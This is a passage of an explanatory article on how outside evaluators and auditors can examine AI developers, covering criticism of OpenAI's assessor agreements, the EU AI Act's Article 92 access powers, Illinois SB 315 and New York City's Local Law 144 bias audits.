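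Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the same story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company approves many of the researchers who will assess it. Transluce's terms let OpenAI screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

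Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint about Slack, because deeper access for the same assignments would not resolve it.

### What the law lets auditors demand

The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation, but it does not specify how evaluators should work, and nobody can enforce it in court. The strongest legal power of access is in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to investigate EU-wide risks, or to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act if the documents the Commission has obtained are insufficient. The Commission can appoint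 independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Its experts don't need an invitation, so they have less reason than METR to worry about losing access. But Article 92 does not name weights or activations, so the Commission may have to argue that they fall under "technical means". The power also doesn't guarantee that the model behind the interface is the one customers use, so the Commission would still need to compare the two or ask for a commitment.

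American states can impose their own duties on developers. Illinois SB 315 relies on third-party audits of companies that build the most advanced models. How much such a law reveals depends on who selects and pays the auditor, which records the auditor can demand, and who may read the report. If developers can choose their auditors and withhold records as trade secrets, mandatory audits may lead to the same dispute as embedded evaluators did.

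New York City requires much less. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum for them.

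The auditor can calculate these ratios from past results without seeing the model, which makes the audit cheap and protects the vendor's secrets. But the ratios don't show whether the tool picks people who do the job well. If the employer supplies the results, the auditor also depends on it to supply all of them. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18, but could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded it did not apply to them.
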